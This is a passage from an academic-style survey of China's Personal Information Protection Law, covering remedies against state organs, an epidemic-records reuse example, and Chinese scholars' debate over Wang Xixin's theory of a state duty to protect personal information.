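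Individuals may also be able to go to court. Wang Qinghua reads Article 50 as allowing an administrative lawsuit when a state organ refuses a request. DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021), an analysis of the first draft, identified obstacles to such suits. In December 2020 the Supreme People's Court had added personal information disputes to its list of civil causes of action but not to its administrative list. Chinese courts also cannot hear administrative suits over defence or foreign policy, and they are reluctant to decide national security matters. Remedies against legislatures and courts were even more doubtful.

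### An illustration: reusing epidemic records

Suppose a district health commission records residents' phone numbers and movements during an epidemic to trace infections. Two years later, the district housing bureau wants those records to find landlords who rent out rooms without registering them.

The health commission did not need consent, because Article 13 covers public health emergencies. But Article 47 required it to delete the records once they had served their purpose. If a law or administrative regulation sets a longer storage period, the commission may only store and secure the records. Giving them to the housing bureau would break the law in either case.

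Article 6 requires processing to be directly related to a clear and reasonable purpose, and Zhao concludes that any processor, public or private, needs fresh consent to use the information for a purpose beyond the original one. Zhao contrasts this with European law, which allows some further uses depending on how closely the purposes are related and what the consequences would be.

The bureau could reply that Article 14 requires processors to obtain consent *again*, which presupposes earlier consent. It could add that finding unregistered rentals is one of its statutory duties, for which Article 13 waives consent. The waiver also covers the separate consent that Article 23 normally requires before one processor passes information to another. Even then, the bureau would have to show that it needs the records. It could inspect buildings instead, so it would struggle to justify using sensitive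 information about everyone's movements.

According to DigiChina, Article 36 of the law's first draft barred state organs from giving personal information to others, including other state organs, without consent or legal authority. The final law's section on state organs has no such rule, and the revising committee's reports to the Standing Committee do not mention its removal.

When DigiChina published its analysis, government policy set the rules for data sharing between agencies. Measures from 2016 presumed that agencies could share government data, but required the requesting agency to state why it needed the data and how it would use them. The State Council's Regulations on Government Data Sharing, which took effect on 1 August 2025, are an administrative regulation, so they can provide the kind of legal authority that Article 34 requires.

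Residents may never learn about the transfer, because the bureau could withhold notice on the ground that it would prompt landlords to clear out their rooms. Residents would then also lose access to their files. A resident who found out could complain, and the district government could order both agencies to correct the violation. But the district government may have arranged the transfer itself. Wang's theory would require the state to prevent this misuse without waiting for a complaint, while Article 68 relies largely on the administration to correct itself.

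### Outside assessments

DigiChina called the first draft's application to all state organs "largely aspirational", although it also saw the beginnings of legal checks on ordinary government work. It urged the legislature to give citizens explicit legal tools against the state. Article 50 does so only for refused requests.

Charles Chao Wang worries that the government could extend its control over the spread of information, because Chinese data processors also have to review users' information for ideological and national security reasons.

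Mark Jia is more sceptical in *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024), writing that China's privacy laws contain exceptions for state surveillance that nobody can review. Jia argues that central leaders use privacy law to present themselves as guardians against criminals, companies and careless local governments, which may soften criticism of their own surveillance. This explains why a government might accept a duty to protect people while leaving its own powers largely intact. It does not refute Wang's constitutional argument, because a state can have a duty to do something that also benefits its leaders.

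Jia also gives examples of limits on public authorities, including a growing number of public-interest lawsuits against state organs, though the authorities keep these lawsuits under control. By June 2019, a national legislative office had declared some local regulations unlawful because it found that letting traffic police search drivers' phones violated citizens' freedom and privacy of correspondence.

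## How Chinese scholars have received the argument

Wang Xixin's article soon drew responses. The first 2022 issue of Global Law Review (环球法律评论) carried articles by Zhu Zhen, Zhang Xiang and Wang Qinghua that all cite it. Zhang Xiang agreed with most of the argument. Wang Qinghua accepted the state's duty but kept individual control at the centre of the law. Zhu Zhen rejected the kind of right on which Wang Xixin bases the duty. Later critics have tended to address the state-duty theory in general, so some of their criticism may fit its other supporters better than it fits Wang Xixin.

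Li Haiping searched CNKI, China's main academic database, in July 2024 and found 197 papers on the state's duty to protect fundamental rights. Only 26 dealt directly with the relations between the parties, and most of those relied on German theory. The count does not measure the influence of Wang's article.

### The imbalance of power

Few of these scholars dispute Wang Xixin's starting point, the power gap between individuals and those who process their information. Wang Qinghua, who cites him on the state's duty, finds that platforms are better able than users to collect and process information and have more social influence. Wang Yuan, whose abstract discusses the power gap without naming Wang Xixin, proposes restraining processors with public power, countering them with individual rights and guiding them by good faith.

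Zhang Xiang adds that the stronger party has fundamental rights too. Article 13 of the constitution, which protects property, may cover a company's use of its data, and other articles support its freedom to run its business. The state therefore needs a statutory basis to restrict a platform for the protection of users, and must not restrict it more than that purpose justifies. Wang can accept this, because a duty to protect one side does not remove the other side's rights. But the imbalance alone then cannot justify every restriction.

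### The constitutional basis

Zhang Xiang expressly agrees with Wang that personal information law has its foundation in the Constitution, but derives the right differently. Wang and Peng Chun relied on personal dignity in Article 38. Zhang places information from people's communications under Article 40 and other personal information under Article 38, reading both in light of the human-rights clause in Article 33.

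If lawyers treated private messages as ordinary personal information, the state might be able to inspect them under looser conditions than Article 40 allows. Zhang's division prevents this. He calls the result a "bundle of fundamental rights", to which other rights could be added, such as equality when an algorithm treats people differently. Zhang's account improves on Wang's derivation and leaves the state's duty intact.

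Zhang also gives the right a different aim, the free development of personality. Suppose a video app uses anonymised data to recommend more and more of the same material. The PIPL does not count anonymised data as personal information, so a right of control would not help the viewer. On Zhang's view, the state may still have to act if the recommendations hinder the viewer's development.

Wang could reply that autonomy, one of his four protected interests, already covers much of this. That reply is fairly strong. Zhang takes the idea of free development from Germany's Basic Law, which states it expressly, but has to read it into the Chinese guarantee of dignity. The idea is also so broad that almost any influence on a person might count as a hindrance, while Wang's narrower interests give a legislature more guidance.

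Li Haiping goes further in a critique in 法学研究 (2023, no. 1), where the abstract refers to "the current theory" without naming anyone. Li objects that the theory interprets the Constitution too philosophically and sets aside the general human-rights clause. In the 2025 article, Li traces the overly philosophical interpretation to the German idea of fundamental rights as an order of values. Rudolf Smend, who developed an early version of this idea in the 1920s, described his own method as non-juristic. Robert Alexy later reached a similar result by disregarding who holds a right, against whom, and to what. Li argues that this removes the relationship that makes something a right.

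Li would begin with the text. Under Article 33, the state "safeguards" (保障) human rights, and a standard Chinese dictionary defines that verb partly as protecting life, property or rights from infringement. Li finds ten provisions with this kind of protective wording. Article 38 is not among them, so Li combines it with Article 33 to derive a duty to protect dignity.

In *作为人权的个人信息权益* (Personal Information Rights and Interests as Human Rights), Lu Zhenhao (2024) also criticises the value-order theory and the neglect of Article 33. Lu argues that the protection of dignity extends from the person to the home, then to correspondence and then to personal information. Lu notes that China's Human Rights Action Plan for 2021–2025 newly lists personal information under civil and political rights. The plan shows how the government classifies the interest, but as a policy document it cannot settle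 what the Constitution means.

Two scholars who accept the state's duty explain why they do not rely on Article 33 alone. Zhang Xiang considers it too abstract to guide decisions, and Wang Qinghua fears that it would lose its content if it were the only basis for every new right. Neither point refutes Li, who combines the clause with more specific articles, so Li's objection succeeds. Wang Xixin can easily meet it, however, by adding Article 33 to his derivation, as the legislature's spokesperson did for the PIPL.

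### Whether individuals have anything to claim

Zhu Zhen cites Wang in a footnote for the term "power-protection model" (权力保护模式) but directs most of the criticism at Gao Fuping's "social control". Zhu's objection depends on the difference between having a duty and owing it to someone. Suppose the law requires a shop to delete old delivery addresses. On the theory of rights that Zhu uses, the shop owes this duty to its customers only if they have some control over the duty, such as the power to demand deletion. If only a regulator can enforce the rule, customers benefit from it but have no right to deletion. Zhu places the right to have personal information protected in this weaker position because its holder must wait for the legislature to write rules and agencies to enforce them.

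Zhu connects this to dignity through the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who imagined a world much like ours but without rights. Feinberg thought its inhabitants would be unable to make claims, and that self-respect depends on being able to make them. Zhu concludes that a law meant to protect dignity needs rights that people can claim. Zhu also argues that general rights can produce new duties. When technology creates an unforeseen harm, a court may use a general right to derive a duty that no statute lists.

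But Zhu concedes that the law should consist mainly of duties and prohibitions, that private-law remedies may work poorly online, and that a right to personal information need not give anyone exclusive control. Zhu even allows that a law without rights might protect people more strongly. In a footnote, Zhu mentions Craig Ihara's argument that people in a Confucian society could respect one another without individual rights if their authorities were reliable and fair. Ihara's argument weakens the link between claims and dignity, but only for people who have reliable and fair authorities.

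A reply can be reconstructed from Wang's paper on the bundle of rights. When the state gives individuals rights that they can enforce in court under Article 50 of the PIPL, the processor owes them something in Zhu's sense. Huang Pei (2025) offers support for this reply in *霍菲尔德权利理论视域下个人信息权的法理重构*, which draws on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. Hohfeld divided the loose word "right" into simpler relations, such as a claim, which always corresponds to another person's duty. Huang argues that Hohfeld's concepts can explain the contents of three types of right or power in the PIPL: the individual's right to have personal information protected, private processors' rights to process it, and public processors' powers to do so.

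The reply works for a customer's claims against a company, but not for the constitutional right, where the state owes the duty and nobody can sue it for failing to legislate. Zhu's alternative has a similar weakness because Chinese courts may not base a judgment on the Constitution. A general right could therefore produce new duties in court only if the legislature first wrote it into a statute.

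Han Siyang's *个人信息保护中的主观公权利* (2023), on subjective rights in administrative law, suggests a way to narrow the gap. Han would infer a right against public authorities from any provision that protects both the public interest and the individual's, while a provision that protects only private interests would create a private right. Someone whose data a company has misused might then have a claim against a regulator that failed to act. Han thinks this would make agencies more willing to enforce the law. Wang's theory could accommodate the proposal, which would give individuals part of what Zhu finds missing.

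Wang Qinghua accepts that the state must intervene because control rights alone cannot correct the imbalance, but still describes the PIPL as a law centred on individual control. Wang Qinghua argues that individual control comes first because all personal information can be traced back to a person. In this view, control by society is derivative and control by capital is a distortion.

As Gao had already argued, the fact that information can be traced to people does not mean they should control it. Wang Qinghua writes that all processors, including the government, still mainly need consent, which is hard to reconcile with the PIPL's broad waiver of consent for statutory duties. Wang Qinghua also says access matters because it lets people check whether a processor has collected too much information or departed from its purpose. Wang Xixin similarly describes access as a tool for supervising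 processors.

Their disagreement matters most when control becomes inconvenient. Wang Qinghua insists that the state may not restrict a fundamental right merely because doing so is useful or makes administration easier. If control is only a tool, a legislature might discard it for those reasons. Wang Xixin could answer that autonomy is itself a protected interest, so the legislature would have to protect it another way. This is only a partial answer, because for some decisions, such as whether to tell an employer about an illness, nothing else protects autonomy as well as letting the person choose.

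### Why private companies bear public-law duties

In the 2023 critique, Li also argues that supporters of the theory misuse the term "objective law" when they apply it to the fundamental right as a whole. Li would treat the right to have the state act as a subjective right. Among the theory's defenders, Zeng Dandan and the article *个人信息权的内涵、逻辑与体系建构* already treat the right to have personal information protected as both a subjective right and objective law. The criticism therefore applies only to versions that leave out the subjective side. Li's correction would have limited practical effect while no court can hear a claim that the state has protected someone too little.

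Li's objection to "indirect effect" rests on the difference between 效力 (binding force) and 效果 (effect). Li argues in 2025 that a constitutional right either binds a company or does not. A right that binds only the state may still affect the company, because the state passes laws to protect the right. Li therefore thinks nobody should speak of indirect binding force. The distinction is useful, but supporters of indirect effect already agree that the company's duties come from legislation.

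The most serious objection in the 2023 article is that the theory cannot explain why private processors bear public-law duties. If fundamental rights bind only the state, it is not obvious why a company must submit to inspections and pay administrative fines. A defender could reply that the state performs its own duty by regulating those who create the risk, as it does with food producers. This explains how companies come to have such duties but not which private parties should have them, since someone who keeps friends' birthdays on a phone also handles personal information.

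Li responds by limiting the state's protection duties to relations of "private power" (私权力), in which one party has superior resources or authority from a social organisation and the other in practice has no choice but to submit. The legislature has some discretion over which relations qualify. Many countries' labour laws, for example, exempt small businesses. Li argues that civil law should treat the parties equally unless one has such power, in which case the law should favour the weaker party, as the PIPL does. Anyone reviewing whether the state has met its duty would first ask whether a relation of private power exists.

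Li's argument develops Wang's theory more than it refutes it, because both start from the same inequality. Wang uses that inequality as a reason for regulation, while Li makes it a condition for the constitutional duty. The condition suits personal information law but seems too narrow for protection duties in general, because the state should also protect people from violent attackers who have no more resources than their victims.

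Li's scheme also makes less difference to companies than the 2023 critique might suggest. Suppose an online shop with great market power keeps detailed records of its customers' purchases. Under Li's scheme, the customers' dignity does not bind the shop directly unless the shop's power comes close to that of the state. The shop owes them what legislation requires, and the legislature must do neither too much nor too little. Supporters of indirect effect would say almost the same. The result differs if a company reads customers' private messages, because Article 40 expressly covers private parties, and Li concludes that it binds them even before the legislature acts.

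### The right as a defence against the state

Zheng Xianjun (2024), in *论数据权利保护的宪法规范逻辑*, argues that "current research" has reduced data rights to an objective norm and a state duty to protect, and so weakened them as a defence against public power. The abstract does not name Wang. Zheng defines data rights as individuals' ownership of their data and power to dispose of it. In Zheng's view, the legislature could limit these rights only by law and in proportion to its purpose, and could not touch their core, which Zheng identifies by reference to dignity.

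The state's duty to protect personal information need not replace the individual's defensive right against the state. Song Fan and Gong Xianghe put the state's own respect for data rights before protection from third parties. They want public authorities to review their own conduct, with public oversight and stronger judicial remedies. Zhang Xiang likewise begins with the right as a defence against the state, then turns to protection from companies.

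These answers meet Zheng's objection in doctrine, but the PIPL gives the objection practical force. Zhang, who supports protection duties, considers the law's remedies against state organs seriously inadequate and warns that this could leave the defensive right without effect. Zhang also finds that the laws meant to define state organs' powers over personal information are far from complete. The identity-card law, for example, deals mainly with officials' duty of confidentiality and barely addresses risks at other stages of processing. A theory whose main test of the state is how well it regulates companies could miss these gaps.

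Wang could, however, adopt Zheng's limits on the state and still reject ownership, because those limits do not depend on it. The German census judgment protected people from the state's collection of data without making them owners of it, and a legislature can limit state power by law and proportionately without deciding who owns the data.

### The place of the Civil Code

The dispute over the Code is older than Wang's article. In *个人信息保护的法律定位* (2020), Zhou Hanhua recounts that the first draft of the Code's general part, published in June 2016, had no provision on personal information. The drafters added one that November, after the case of Xu Yuyu, a student who died after fraudsters used leaked information to cheat her out of her tuition money. Zhou argued that civil legislation had forced two different institutions together by placing personal information beside privacy. Like Wang, he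 rejected the civil-law foundation, but he kept the idea of a right to *control* personal information, as a new right in public law. Wang rejects control as well.

Wang Liming and Ding Xiaodong call the Civil Code the PIPL's foundation and argue that courts and regulators should apply the two together. This position is compatible with Ding's 2018 article, which also proposed reforming private law. Wang and Ding's abstract does not mention Wang Xixin's theory.

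Wang Qinghua denies that the Code is the general law behind the PIPL. The Code mainly governs relations between equals, while the PIPL governs unequal relations and applies to state organs. Wang Qinghua adds that the Cybersecurity Law is older than the Code and closer to the PIPL in subject, and that the PIPL should prevail where it conflicts with the Code. For instance, the Code defines personal information as information that can identify someone, while the PIPL covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A record of the web pages a known customer visited may fall more clearly under the second definition.

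Wang Qinghua and Zhou call the PIPL the "basic law" of its field. The phrase describes the law's role but does not give it a higher rank. Under the Constitution, the full National People's Congress passes basic laws, as it did with the Code, but its Standing Committee passed the PIPL.

Li blames the legislators for the confusion. Li argues that the Code should have dealt only with personal information in relations without private power. But it also contains rules for unequal relations, which the PIPL repeats, and Li thinks this choice largely caused the scholarly dispute.

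Lü Bingbin (2024) takes a middle position in *数字时代个人信息保护权利基础的二元融贯论*, arguing that personal information law rests on both a fundamental right and a civil right. The two can complement each other in public and private law if their content and underlying values are consistent.

Wang's three-layer scheme suggests a similar answer, since it gives civil law its own layer. The Code cannot be the foundation of the whole PIPL, because it hardly explains the powers of regulators or the limits on state organs. But a person who sues for damages still needs the general rules of tort, as Wang Qinghua accepts, so it is reasonable to call the Code foundational for that part of the law.

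### Recent work on AI and data property

Two recent abstracts deal with questions close to Wang's without mentioning the state-duty theory. In *生成式人工智能背景下的个人信息保护*, Ye Xiongbiao (2025) argues that existing theories and rules cannot deal with automated data processing on the scale of generative AI. Ye would make risk control central and use the state's coercive power to restrain those who design, develop and provide these systems. This proposal resembles Wang's preference for regulation, but Ye, like Ding in 2018, bases it on the risks of the technology.

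In *个人信息权益与数据产权的关系释论*, Wang Nian (2026) starts from the economic value of data and argues that individuals and processors create that value together and should hold parallel rights in it. Individuals would manage their share through their personal information rights, while lawful processors would have property rights to hold, use and commercially exploit the data. Neither side would have absolute priority, and governance rules would replace exclusive entitlements.

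This proposal reflects the same distrust of exclusive control as Wang Xixin's argument, but it could make the state's duty harder to perform. A company with a property right in its customer data has a stronger objection to a regulator's order to delete them. On Wang Xixin's theory, the legislature could create such rights only if they left enough room to protect the people the data describe.
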